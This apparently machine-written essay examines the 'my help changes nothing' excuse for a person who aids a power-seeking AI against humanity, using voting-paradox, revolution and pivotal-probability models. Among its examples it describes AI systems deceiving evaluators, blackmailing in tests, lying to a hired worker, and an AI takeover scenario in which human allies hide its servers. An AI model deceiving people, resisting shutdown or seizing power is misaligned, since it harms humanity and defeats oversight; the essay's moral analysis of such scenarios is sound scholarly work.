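# The claim that one person's help changes nothing, as an excuse for aiding a stronger AI

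## The excuse and the four claims inside it

The claim that one person's help changes nothing is an excuse that someone might give for helping an artificial intelligence (AI) in a struggle against human beings. In this hypothetical situation, informed people expect the AI to win, though not with certainty, which makes it the stronger side, and the AI offers a reward to those who help it. A person who knowingly helps the AI against other humans for personal reward is a defector. A defector can give this excuse without thinking the AI's victory is good, since the excuse is only that the outcome would have been the same without their help. People have long given the same excuse for not voting and for taking jobs in weapons research. The philosopher Jonathan Glover sorted its varieties in a 1975 essay that appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003).

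### Misaligned AI and its human helpers

An AI is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society as a whole. This is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Misalignment can arise unintentionally because developers cannot fully predict what training will produce. Sometimes they reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment the survey describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. An AI can also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

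Failures like these are far from a war. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which counts as misaligned but threatens nobody. The worry about a struggle needs a further argument. More power, more resources and a better chance of survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal, an argument that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) attributes to many writers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* that an AI with unwelcome goals might also foresee that humans would reprogram it or switch it off, which would give it a reason to disempower them first. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers in 2021 for the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking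 AI by 2070, their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

An AI in such a struggle would have practical reasons to want people on its side. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* imagines a very large population of AI copies that is vulnerable because humans could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the AI's base would officially belong to humans and be hard for the authorities to detect. In return, the AI could give its allies valuable intellectual property, instructions for making a great deal of money, or a promise of better treatment once it was in charge. An AI that already controlled enough robots and weapons might need little of this help. AI agents can already pay people to do physical tasks through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February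 2026. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), it reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

### The argument

Suppose that a technician has the night shift at a data centre. An AI is fighting for control of the country, and informed observers give it four chances in five. (The other one in five is the upset probability, the chance that the side expected to lose wins.) The government has told every data centre to disconnect its machines. The AI offers the technician a fortune, payable after its victory, if she leaves one hall connected. She would rather the humans won. She might reason as follows:

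1. My help will not change who wins.
2. The only harm in helping the AI is the harm of its winning.
3. So my help will harm nobody.
4. If I help, I get a reward that I would not otherwise get.
5. I may take a reward for an act that harms nobody.
6. So I may take the reward.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is easy to overlook and often false. A struggle can end sooner or later and with more or fewer dead, and one hall of machines might affect that even if the winner stays the same. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, lists overlooking this possibility among the common mistakes about making no difference. Climate change will occur whatever one household does, but it can be more or less severe. The fifth premise is a moral principle, and anyone who thinks it is wrong to join a wrongful project, whatever their own effect on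 it, will reject that principle.

The excuse depends mostly on the first premise, which the AI's odds of winning cannot establish on their own. How likely the AI is to win is separate from how much the technician adds to its chances. The AI may be a strong favourite partly because of halls like hers, and even in an evenly matched struggle, one small helper could be almost irrelevant.

### Pivotal choices, thresholds and effects

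A threshold is the amount of help at which the outcome changes. In Glover's example of an election, a candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. A person's choice is pivotal, or decisive, if the outcome would have been different had only that person chosen otherwise. For example, the chair's vote is pivotal when the rest of the committee is split five to five.

A person's marginal contribution is how much their help changes the chance, timing or severity of an outcome, after accounting for how everyone else responds. A nurse who takes a post that an equally good nurse would otherwise have filled may work hard all year, yet have a marginal contribution to the ward of about zero.

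The expected effect of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Venkatesh illustrates this with a partly loaded gun aimed at a person. If one chamber in six holds a bullet that would kill, pulling the trigger has an expected effect of one sixth of a death. The person holding the gun can work this out beforehand, even though it becomes clear only afterwards whether a particular pull was pivotal.

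### Four claims

Someone who says "my help will not change who wins" may have any of these in mind:

- The winner is already certain.
- My share is too small to matter.
- Someone else would supply the same help.
- An effect this small or unlikely carries no moral weight.

People easily confuse the four claims. Venkatesh finds that even philosophers writing about climate change have failed to distinguish tiny impacts from what he calls pre-emption, where someone else would have done the same thing. But the claims are independent, and small changes to the technician's night can make any one of them true while the other three are false.

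Suppose that an hour before making its offer, the AI destroyed every means humans had to resist, so the winner is now certain. Suppose also that the technician's hall still holds a tenth of the country's processors, that nobody else has the keys, and that even the slightest effect would count morally. Her help cannot change who wins, and the excuse is right about that. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) likewise concludes that when some people are certain to bring about a harm whatever anyone else does, others achieve nothing by holding back, and the fault lies with the people who bring it about. However, the AI is still offering the technician a fortune, which is some evidence that the struggle is not over, or that the hall would affect how long it lasts or how many people die.

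For her share to be too small to matter, the struggle must be open and her help must fall short of anything that could tip it. Suppose the AI needs computing time in whole blocks of 1,000 hours, and an unfinished block is useless. Without her help, it will have 400 hours of its last block by dawn, when the time runs out. The technician has one machine in a cupboard instead of a hall full of them, and it can supply one hour. No one else would make up that hour, and any real effect, however small, would count. Her hour is wasted because it is small; 600 hours would have completed the block. She can say this only because she knows where the threshold is. Without that knowledge, she could make only the weaker claim that her hour would probably be wasted.

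The size of the struggle does not make one person's help too small to matter. *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College course summary of Glover's essay, uses his term "size illusion" for this kind of mistaken inference. For example, a donor concludes that because a gift to famine relief will not end the famine, it will make no significant difference to anyone, when it may save a life.

Replaceability is the extent to which the same help would have come from elsewhere if this person had refused. Suppose the technician is again in charge of the large hall, and leaving it connected raises the AI's chance of winning from 70% to 80%. A colleague on the same shift has the same keys and has already agreed to leave the hall connected if she will not. Either side may still win, the help is large, and a ten-point change matters morally if anything does. But her marginal contribution is zero,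 because the chance is 80% whether she accepts or refuses. If the colleague had only a 50% chance of leaving the hall connected, her refusal would lower the AI's chance by five points on average, and the excuse would fail.

The last claim is about moral weight. In this version of the case, only the technician has the keys and no colleague would step in. The AI has enough computing power elsewhere and would need her hall only if several other sites failed on the same night. The chance of that is one in a million, but if it happened, the hall would decide who wins. She can now say only that her help almost certainly won't change the outcome. To keep her excuse, she needs a moral principle that one-in-a-million chances count for nothing, and no fact about the war, the hall or her colleagues could establish it. If the principle is correct, the claim about moral weight is true here and the other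 three are false.

Within that last claim, a small difference is also distinct from an unlikely one. As quoted in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Julia Nefsky separates cases with an extremely small chance of making a difference, such as voting, from cases with a chance of making only a very tiny difference. The technician's one-in-a-million chance of deciding a war belongs with voting. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, thought the two "intuitively, very different". He thought it plausible, though mistaken, to call an imperceptible benefit no benefit, but not plausible to call a very tiny chance no chance.

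### Self-interest and moral defence

The technician can use the excuse in deciding what would be best for herself, or in answering someone who says that she did wrong. The same facts weigh differently in the two uses. Write δ for the amount by which her help raises the AI's chance of winning. If she cares only about herself, helping is worth roughly

qR − hP − δL

where q is the chance that the AI wins and keeps its promise, R the value of the reward to her, h the chance that the humans win and punish her, P the cost of that punishment, and L what the AI's victory would cost her personally. If δ is one in a million, the last term is negligible unless L is enormous next to the reward and the punishment. As a piece of selfish reasoning, then, the excuse can be correct: her effect on the war gives her almost no reason to refuse. It does not follow that accepting pays. An AI that has won may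 have no further need to keep its promise, and on the observers' odds the humans still win one time in five.

In a moral defence, L has to include everyone's losses. If each of eight billion people would lose as much as she would from an AI victory, raising its chance by one in a million has the same expected effect as imposing that loss on 8,000 people for certain. The term that a selfish person could drop may now be larger than all the others. Parfit makes the general point that when an act may affect very many people, their number roughly cancels out the small chance of affecting them.

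If δ is exactly zero, because the war is over or because a colleague would certainly have done the same, the last term disappears from both sums. Only the moral defence needs the claim that tiny effects carry no moral weight, so a purely selfish technician can do without it.

### Duress, ignorance and siding with the AI

Karnofsky's list of ways to recruit human allies includes threats and deception as well as genuine promises. The excuse concerns defectors who accept a promise and would give up only a reward by refusing. Other people who help an AI might defend themselves quite differently. Threats are a realistic possibility. *Agentic misalignment* reports that when the AI company Anthropic tested models in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. A technician who leaves the hall connected because the AI has threatened her child could admit that her help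 decided the war and still ask for mercy because she acted under duress.

Ignorance excuses in another way. 80,000 Hours recounts how, in early 2023, an AI hired a worker through the service Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep bots out. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the AI told him that it was a person with a vision impairment, so he helped an AI without knowing it. *Positive and Negative Relevance*, a philosophical discussion of what people bring about by acting or by failing to act, makes a similar allowance for someone who opens a gate without knowing it. The defector, by contrast, knows whom she is helping and against whom. She may be badly wrong about δ, the amount her help adds, but that mistake doesn't make her ignorant of the act itself.

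Some people might help because they think the AI ought to win. 80,000 Hours mentions the suggestion that AI systems would be humanity's "worthy successors". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people might direct an AI to undermine human control because they think less human control is desirable, but adds that nobody knows how common such motives are. Helpers of this kind want to make a difference. A defector hopes for proof that his help will change nothing, but if the technician's colleague believes in the AI's cause, that proof takes away his main reason to help.

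## The paradox of voting and how far defection resembles it

Under a simple model of self-interest, almost nobody would vote in a large election, yet many people do. This is the paradox of voting, which goes back to the economist Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A citizen who stays home because one vote will not matter reasons much like the technician, so scholars' answers to the citizen may also apply to the technician. Some carry over well, but one of the best known depends on abstention limiting itself, since each remaining vote matters more as others abstain, whereas defection may encourage more defection.

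### The calculus of voting

In Downs's model, a citizen votes for the party whose government she expects to benefit her more, and abstains if she expects no difference. Downs allowed for altruism, since helping others can itself benefit the helper. But even a citizen who sees a large difference between the parties has little reason to vote if the result will be the same without her. A single vote, Downs wrote, is "lost in a sea of other votes" (quoted by the blogger DBx, 2017). He concluded that the citizen also has little reason to become well informed. Likewise, a selfish technician has little reason to find out how much her hall matters to the AI, except perhaps to bargain for a higher price.

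The political scientists Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, put the decision into a formula that later writers still use:

R = pB − C + D

R is the net return from voting, p is the chance that the vote changes who wins, B is the benefit to the voter if her candidate wins, C is the cost of voting, and D is the satisfaction of doing a duty. The chance p is smaller than it may seem. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, a philosophical defence of voting, points out that breaking a tie is worth only half of B if a coin toss would otherwise settle the election.

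Suppose a voter values her candidate's victory at $10,000, voting costs her $10 in time and travel, and p is one in ten million. Then pB is a tenth of a cent. Without D, she loses almost $10 by voting, and she would have to value the victory at $100 million to break even. Yet turnout is often high even where voting is voluntary. The review *Rational Theories of Voter Turnout* repeats a description of turnout as "the paradox that ate rational choice theory", though it treats that verdict as too strong.

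### Tullock's paradox of revolution

The closest precedent for the defector's reasoning comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In *The paradox of revolution* (1971), he imagined a country with a corrupt and oppressive ruler whom revolutionaries want to replace with a good government. Each person can join the revolt, join the ruler's forces or stay neutral. Tuncer (2010), in *Incentives to Revolt*, reprints the equations. With the letters changed to match the technician's sum, a person who joins the revolt instead of staying neutral gains

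δG + (v + δ)R − (1 − v − δ)P − wI + E

where G is what the better government would be worth to him, v the chance that the revolt succeeds without him, and δ the amount he adds to that chance. R is now his private reward if the revolt succeeds, and P his punishment if it fails. He also faces a chance w of an injury that would cost him I, and he gets some entertainment, E, from taking part. If δ is close to zero, this becomes approximately

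vR − (1 − v)P − wI + E

The public good, G, gives a person almost no reason to join a revolt, because if the revolt succeeds he will live under the better government whether he joined or not. His decision depends on the reward, the punishment, the danger and the excitement.

Tullock wrote a similar equation for joining the ruler. If the danger and excitement are the same on both sides, a comparison of the two equations shows that a person does better with the revolt when

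v(R + P′) > (1 − v)(P + R′)

where R′ is the ruler's reward for his defenders and P′ is what the revolutionaries would do to them. When the two sides offer equal rewards and threaten equal punishments, he joins whichever side is more likely to win. He might believe that the revolution would do enormous good and still fight for the ruler.

The technician's own effect on the war is again small enough to leave out. Suppose the AI's reward is worth 10 to her and the punishment for helping it, if it loses, is worth −20. If the AI has an 80% chance of winning and is certain to keep its word, she can expect 8 from the reward and −4 from the punishment, a net gain of 4. If its chance of winning is only 50%, she can expect to lose 5. If its chance is 80% but she thinks it only 50% likely to keep its word, she can expect to break even.

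Tullock may not have described revolutionaries correctly. Some evidence fits his theory. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) recounts the political scientist Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam, where movements helped peasants with rents, officials and court cases, but only if they joined. But somebody must first build an organisation that can provide such benefits, and the founders face the original problem with nobody to reward them. Courtois and colleagues also mention that Lenin told an audience in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles, which suggests he was not working for a post in the new regime.

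These objections are weaker against a Tullock-style account of defectors, who by definition help for a personal reward. An AI that already has money or valuable knowledge can also reward its first helper without first building a movement. Its human opponents may still face the founders' problem, since each of them would benefit from a resistance that someone else organised.

### A sense of duty

In the voting example, a sense of duty worth a little over $10 is enough for the voter to go to the polls. But almost any behaviour becomes rational once a theorist adds a large enough satisfaction to the sum. In a 2006 note on the article, also called *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Ordeshook recalled that he and Riker had mainly wanted to show that people respond sensibly to how close an election is. He acknowledged that adding D raised the question of whether they had turned rationality into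 a tautology. Models of revolution have a similar term. According to Courtois and colleagues, Morris Silver replaced Tullock's entertainment value in 1974 with a "psychic income" that ranged from duty to one's country to a taste for conspiracy.

Because p does not multiply D, a sense of duty can give the technician a reason to refuse even if her hall is useless to the AI. That reason may not be strong enough, since voting takes most people about an hour, whereas refusing the AI costs the technician a fortune. The duty not to betray people in a war may be much stronger than the duty to vote, but high turnout is not evidence that it is. Tullock thought that people would take some risks for the fun of it, "but not very severe ones", and a sense of duty may have similar limits. The AI can also keep raising its offer until it finds people whose sense of duty is weaker than their wish for the money.

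### Concern for other people

Tullock argued that caring about the common good would make little difference, because that concern would still be multiplied by δ, the tiny chance that one person changes the outcome. The philosopher Gregory Kavka reached the same conclusion even for a perfect utilitarian, someone who counts everyone's interests equally. In *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, Tännsjö (2007) replies with Parfit's point that a tiny chance of making a difference can be offset by the large number of people it would affect.

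*Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* gives exact conditions for this argument. Suppose that there are N citizens, that the better candidate's victory would benefit each of them by b on average, and that a vote costs c and has a chance d of making or breaking a tie. For a voter who counts everyone equally, voting is worthwhile if

½ × bN × d > c

If d is at least 1/N, the size of the electorate cancels out, and she should vote whenever b is more than twice c. For example, the paper estimates that electing a candidate who would spend public money 5% more efficiently would benefit each American by about $500, far more than the cost of a trip to the polls. The paper argues that d is often at least 1/N when both candidates have a realistic chance of winning.

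This argument works even if people care about strangers less than themselves, as most do. With the $500 benefit, a voting cost of $10 and a d of exactly 1/N, a voter should vote if she gives a stranger's gain more than 4% of the weight of her own. Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* finds something similar in a model of protest. The chance of being pivotal is inversely proportional to the size of the society, but if each citizen cares a little about every other, the value of success grows in proportion to that size. So however large the society is, some people protest even though they personally lose by it.

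The reward for defecting is much larger than the burden of voting, but the potential harm is much larger too. Suppose again that the technician's help raises the AI's chance of winning by one in a million and that eight billion people would lose from its victory. If each would lose the equivalent of $1 million, the expected loss to other people is $8 billion. Even if helping brought her a net gain worth $10 million, she should refuse if she gives a stranger's loss more than 1/800 of the weight of her own.

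Her δ could be much smaller than that. If it were one in eight billion, the expected loss to others would be only $1 million, and accepting would be worthwhile even for someone who counted everyone equally. The excuse would then be sound, judged on expected effects alone. If δ is one in a million, the excuse is not sound, and a technician who accepts anyway has to defend how little she cares about other people.

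### Choosing as one of many

People often reason about voting as members of a group, thinking that if people like them stay at home, their side will lose. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1977 that a selfish calculation could not justify voting in a large election, and that voters need an ethical principle about what people in their position should do.

In 1984 the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked participants to imagine supporting one of two parties in an election that also had many unaligned voters. One group read that turnout among the parties' supporters would decide the result, and the other that the unaligned voters would. A participant's own vote had the same causal effect in both cases. Yet the first group thought their party was more likely to win if they voted than if they abstained, and they were more willing to vote than the second group. Quattrone and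 Tversky called this the voter's illusion. Participants took their own choice as a sign of what like-minded people would do, and then acted as if that choice could change what those people did.

Some philosophers deny that this reasoning is a mistake. Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she was going to perform, so she should consider what her choice indicates about other people. Suppose 1,000 technicians receive the same offer. The AI has a 60% chance of winning if they all refuse and an 80% chance if they all accept, with each acceptance adding the same amount. Accepting is worth 1 to our technician whatever the others do, and an AI victory would be worth −10 to her.

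Her own acceptance raises the AI's chance by 0.02 percentage points, which lowers her expected payoff by 0.002. If she counts only that, she accepts. But if she is sure that the others will choose as she does, she can also infer from her own acceptance that all 1,000 halls will stay connected. That is worth −2 to her, so she refuses, even though she cares only about herself. Even if the others are not exact copies of her, refusing is better on these numbers if she expects the share of acceptances to be more than 50 percentage points higher when she accepts than when she refuses.

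A causal decision theorist counts only what the technician's choice causes, and her refusal doesn't affect what the other technicians choose. Whether ten of them accept or 900, she is better off by 0.998 if she accepts too. She may be sorry to learn that she and her colleagues are the kind of people who accept, but refusing would not change her colleagues.

The dispute matters less if the technicians are not much alike. They may have different debts, families and offers, whereas supporters of one party share views and hear the same appeals. Once a technician knows how the others chose, her own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so evidential decision theory gives her no extra reason to refuse.

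The economist John Roemer proposed an approach in which each person asks what she would like everyone to do together, and then does her part. Unlike the evidential argument, it does not treat choices as evidence. In what he calls a Kantian equilibrium, nobody would want everyone to raise or lower their contribution by the same proportion. By this test, the technicians would refuse if each preferred that they all refuse. But the test is a rule for people who want to cooperate, and it gives a technician who wants only the reward no selfish reason to follow it.

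### Why abstention limits itself

The voting example fixed p at one in ten million, but p depends on how many other people vote, and they are making the same calculation. If everyone else stayed at home because they thought one vote could not matter, a single voter would choose the government. So universal abstention is not an equilibrium (a state in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice) unless voting is more trouble than the result is worth.

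The political scientists Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal built models on this idea. In 1983 they showed that even a large electorate can have equilibria with high turnout if people know the size of each side and how much trouble voting is. In their 1985 model, voters were uncertain how much trouble voting was for others, and most of that turnout disappeared. In a large electorate, almost the only people who still voted were those who found it practically no trouble or enjoyed it.

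The economist Roger Myerson later analysed what he called Poisson games, in which the number of players is itself random and follows the Poisson distribution. This makes the chance of a tie easy to calculate. If two evenly matched candidates each expect m votes, the chance that one more vote changes the winner is about

1 / √(4πm)

With a benefit of $10,000 and a cost of $10, voting is worthwhile as long as the chance that one vote changes the result is above one in a thousand. People drop out until each side has about 80,000 voters. In an electorate of 100 million, that is a turnout of 0.16%, so the model does not explain why tens of millions vote. It does show that abstention can limit itself, because as people on both sides drop out, each remaining vote is more likely to change the result.

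### Why defection can feed itself

In an election, a candidate needs only more votes than her rival, so the number required to win falls as turnout falls. Resistance to an AI may need a fixed amount of help. Suppose that there are 101 technicians and that the humans will hold out only if at least 61 of them disconnect their halls. Our technician's choice is pivotal if exactly 60 of the other 100 refuse the AI's offer. If they decide independently, her chance of being pivotal depends on how likely each of them is to refuse:

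| Chance that each of the others refuses | Chance that her choice is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 430,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 120 |
| 60% | 1 in 12 |
| 50% | 1 in 90 |
| 40% | 1 in 41,000 |

As the chance of refusal falls from 80% to 60%, each person who still resists becomes more important, just as voters do when others abstain. Below 60% the effect reverses. Each further defection makes the remaining resisters less likely to reach the threshold, which weakens their reason to resist, so more of them defect. Shadmehr gives the general rule that a person is most likely to be pivotal when the share of people expected to take part equals the share required.

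When informed people expect the AI to win, they may already expect too few resisters, and then each further defection makes the remaining resisters less likely to be pivotal. A defector can also do more damage than an abstainer. A voter who stays at home takes one vote from her side, but a technician who leaves her hall connected withdraws her help from the humans and also gives the AI computing power, which may raise the number of resisters the humans need. An election can also become lopsided if only one party's supporters stay at home, but abstention may reduce both sides, whereas defectors all leave the same one. The economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech describe a similar unravelling among people deciding whether to do something immoral.

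Defection can feed itself in another way, through the reward and the punishment. As more people defect, the AI becomes more likely to win and pay them, and the humans become less likely to win and punish them. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, models this process for subjects who might turn against a dictator, and his equations also fit defectors from the human side. Suppose that the humans are certain to win if nobody defects, and that their chance falls in step with s, the share of people who do. A defector gets a reward G if the AI wins and a punishment C if the humans win, and the most cautious person minds the punishment twice as much as the boldest. The next person to defect then gains if

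sG > (1 − s²)C

The tipping point is at 62% of the group if the reward and the punishment are equally large, and at 30% if the reward is three times the punishment. When people expect fewer defectors than this, defecting is not worthwhile and everyone returns to the human side, but when they expect more, everyone defects. The whole group can go over to the AI even if each person's direct effect on the war is negligible and nobody believes their own choice affects it.

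Since expectations drive this process, the AI would benefit from appearing to have many helpers, whether or not it did. Tuncer describes theories of revolution in which rebels care more about looking powerful than about winning people's sympathy, because people want to be on the winning side. By the same reasoning, the human side would have a motive to hide defections.

Still, expecting others to act does not always make people more willing to join them. Shadmehr discusses an experiment by Davide Cantoni and colleagues in Hong Kong, in which potential protesters became less likely to protest after learning that turnout would be higher than they had thought. He argues that a protest with modest aims needs few people, so extra protesters make each one less necessary, whereas people trying to topple a strong regime encourage one another. In his model, a regime can even become more likely to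 fall when its overthrow requires more people, because each of them then feels more needed. Technicians might likewise be more likely to keep refusing if they know that nearly all of them must refuse than if they think fewer would be enough.

### Payment, influence, visibility and order

Voters in an ordinary election receive no private payment for staying at home or changing sides, but the AI pays its helpers. If it pays only after it wins, the first favour also changes a helper's interests. A technician who has left one hall connected now gains a fortune if the AI wins and faces punishment if it loses. This gives her a new selfish reason to help again, and the larger her effect on the war, the stronger that reason is.

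Each voter has one vote, but people differ greatly in what they can do for an AI. Tännsjö makes this point about revolutions, which involve many tasks, and perhaps only a few people could take over a particular one. He adds that a person may be crucial to a small group, the group to a region and the region to the whole revolution. If each of these three links has a one in ten chance of being decisive, given the ones before it, the person has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the revolution, however many millions take part. According to Apolte, Tullock himself thought that dictators had more to fear from high officials than from crowds. The average person's negligible effect is therefore poor evidence about the effect of someone who runs a power grid or holds the only keys to a data centre.

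Unequal influence also affects rewards and punishments. Tuncer describes a model by Roemer in which Lenin promises people a new distribution of income and the tsar threatens penalties. In the model, the tsar does best to threaten the poor most severely, because they add most to the revolution's chance of success. Both sides in a war with an AI would have similar reasons to concentrate on the people whose help matters most, so these people could expect larger offers and harsher threats.

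A secret ballot hides each vote from other voters and from anyone who might want to buy it. An AI that pays for help needs some way to check that it got the help, and other people may find out too. If each defection becomes known and prompts half of another on average, one defector brings about two defections in total, including her own. If each prompts nine tenths of another, the total is ten. The defections she prompts are part of her marginal contribution, even if the computing power in her own hall makes no difference.

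Voters usually choose without knowing the running total, but people may defect over weeks or months and watch what others do. An early defector can start a movement, and a late one may be able to see that the threshold has already been passed. Tuncer recounts an example from the political theorist Michael Taylor, in which a rebellion begins when a soldier fires on a crowd. Taylor argued that it is very hard to prove that conditions were ripe and the rebellion would have come sooner or later, since the same conditions might have lasted for years without one if the soldier had not fired.

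## The chance that one contribution decides the outcome

The examples so far have assumed a value for δ, the technician's effect on the AI's chance of winning. Researchers have estimated the equivalent figure for a voter, and their answers for elections of the same size differ by thousands of orders of magnitude. Nearly all of that gap comes from different assumptions about whether people know in advance how much support each side has. If they are unsure, as they usually are, one vote's chance of deciding a contested election is often not far from one divided by the number of voters. But a struggle with an AI may lack a feature this result depends on, and it may have no sharp threshold at all.

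### The coin-toss model

Suppose that N other people vote, where N is even, and that each of them independently supports the favourite with probability r, as if tossing a weighted coin. Usher (2011), in *An Alternative Explanation of the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, works through the chance of a tie. Any one pattern of votes with exactly half on each side has the probability r^(N/2) × (1 − r)^(N/2). The number of such patterns is N! / [(N/2)!]², and Stirling's approximation for factorials turns this into about 2^N × √(2/πN). The chance of a tie, d, is the product of the two:

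d ≈ √(2/πN) × [4r(1 − r)]^(N/2)

If r is exactly one half, the square bracket equals 1 and only the square root is left. With four voters, six of the sixteen equally likely voting patterns (37.5%) are ties, and the formula gives 40%. With a million voters, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250. Making the electorate 100 times larger makes a tie only ten times less likely, so a single person has a surprisingly large influence in this version of the model.

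For any other value of r, the bracket is below 1, and the formula raises it to a very large power. Owen and Grofman showed in *To vote or not to vote* that the chance of a tie falls slowly while r stays very close to one half, and extremely fast as r moves further away. With a million voters, the chance is about 1 in 9,300 if r is 50.1%, and about 1 in 6.5 trillion trillion if r is 50.5%.

The philosopher Jason Brennan based a well-known argument against voting on this model. He took the 122,293,322 voters of the 2004 US presidential election and gave each a 50.5% chance of supporting the better candidate. The chance of a tie is then below 1 in 10^2,659. Even if that candidate's victory were worth $33 billion to the public, a vote for the candidate would be worth far less than a millionth of a penny. If the technician's position were like this, she could reasonably leave δ out of the sum.

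### Uncertainty about the level of support

Anyone who accepts Brennan's figure also has to accept that the election's result is almost certain in advance. When many people toss the same weighted coin, the total number of heads is almost perfectly predictable. Usher considers 100,000 voters who each have a 49% chance of supporting the left party. The party's expected total is 49,000 votes, with a standard deviation of about 160, so to win it would need a total more than six standard deviations above that. Anyone who believed this would bet $10 million to win one cent on the party's defeat. For Brennan's election, *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* compares the underdog's chance of winning or drawing with that of a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row.

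Real forecasters do not know r. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, complained that for decades most calculations had assumed voters know in advance how many people will vote for each candidate. He said that I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer published the correct method in 1975, but other researchers ignored it. Their method averages the chance of a tie over all possible values of r.

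The simplest case is complete ignorance, in which r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Every total from 0 to N votes is then equally likely, so the chance of a tie is 1/(N + 1). For other beliefs about r, Mulligan and Hunter (2001), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, show that the chance is about

f(½) / (N + 1)

where f(½) is the probability density of r at one half. A density of 1 is what complete ignorance gives, and the density is higher if people expect a result near 50%. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, apply the same rule to actual forecasts of US presidential elections, dividing a state forecast's density at 50% by the number of voters in the state.

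If support is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the density is 10 and the chance of a tie is about 10/N. Usher points out that the whole range can shift without changing this figure. If support is equally likely to be anywhere from 49% to 59%, one party has a 90% chance of winning, yet a tie is exactly as likely as when the parties were level. The chance of a tie disappears only when the range no longer includes 50%, and the winner is then certain.

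The same correction applies to the example of the 101 technicians, at least 61 of whom must disconnect their halls, because the chances given there assumed a known refusal rate. If one technician thinks the rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 80%, the chance that her choice decides the outcome is about 1 in 40.

### Two minimum values

The philosopher Toby Ord found a way to set a floor under d without estimating the density at all. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, uses only the number of other voters, N, and the upset probability, u. His one substantial assumption is that the forecast has a single peak, so that results become no more likely as they get further from the most likely one. The proof is short:

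1. The peak is on one side of the 50% mark or exactly on it, so at least one side has no peak of its own.
2. On that side, results never become less likely as they approach a tie. A tie is therefore at least as likely as any single result there.
3. That side contains N/2 possible results. Their combined probability is at least u, because u is the smaller of the two candidates' chances.
4. A tie is at least as likely as the average of those results, so d ≥ u ÷ (N/2) = 2u/N.

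The minimum chance of deciding the outcome is 1/N when the candidates are evenly matched, 1/(5N) when the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and 1/(50N) when that chance is 1%.

The threshold need not be one half. If a side needs a share m of the votes, where m is at least one half, the minimum becomes u/(mN). Since m is at most 1, the chance of being pivotal is at least u/N wherever the threshold lies. Suppose that 10,000 technicians control equally useful halls, that the number who disconnect them will settle the war, and that the AI has an 80% chance of winning. If the single-peak assumption holds, each technician has at least a 1 in 50,000 chance of being pivotal. The people who vote in an election are roughly the people it affects, but here the choices of 10,000 people affect eight billion. One technician's defection therefore has at least the same expected effect as imposing an AI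 victory on 160,000 people for certain.

Zach Barnett proved a higher minimum in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*. He needs only the part of the single-peak assumption that makes a tie at least as likely as any particular result in which the favourite loses. He also assumes that if the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that she finishes within ten percentage points of her rival. In US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, the leader in the polls lost twelve times, eleven of them within that margin.

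The favourite fails to win with probability u, so the chance that she fails and still gets between 45% and 50% of the vote is at least u/2. That band contains N/20 possible results, and a tie is at least as likely as any of them. Therefore

d ≥ (u/2) ÷ (N/20) = 10u/N

This is five times Ord's minimum. Now d reaches 1/N if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and a vote in Brennan's election is worth at least $134.92 to the public. But all the evidence for narrow upsets comes from elections. If an AI that everyone expected to win lost, it might lose overwhelmingly, so Ord's weaker result is safer to use here.

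Neither result guarantees 1/N in every contest. In the comments under his blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman cites California, where 15 to 20 million people vote in a presidential election and a tie is much less likely than 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's proof because the Republican candidate has almost no chance there and u is close to zero.

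Another comment under the post raises a harder problem, using the example of an intelligence analyst who expects an even split in Florida, then discovers that foreign agents control the voting machines. Her vote's chance of mattering drops to zero, although voters are as divided as before. The proof covers only contests that the contributions settle. If the humans' 20% chance of winning depends on a hidden flaw in the AI's weapons, and not on how many halls stay connected, the technician cannot put that 20% into the formula. She needs the chance that the halls will decide the war, and the chance that the humans will win if they do.

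### Joining a side and switching sides

Ord's minimum applies to a choice between the two sides. A person who chooses between helping one side and staying out has half as much effect. If the other voters tie and a coin toss would settle the election, voting for a candidate instead of abstaining raises her chance of winning from one half to 1, while voting for her instead of her rival raises it from 0 to 1.

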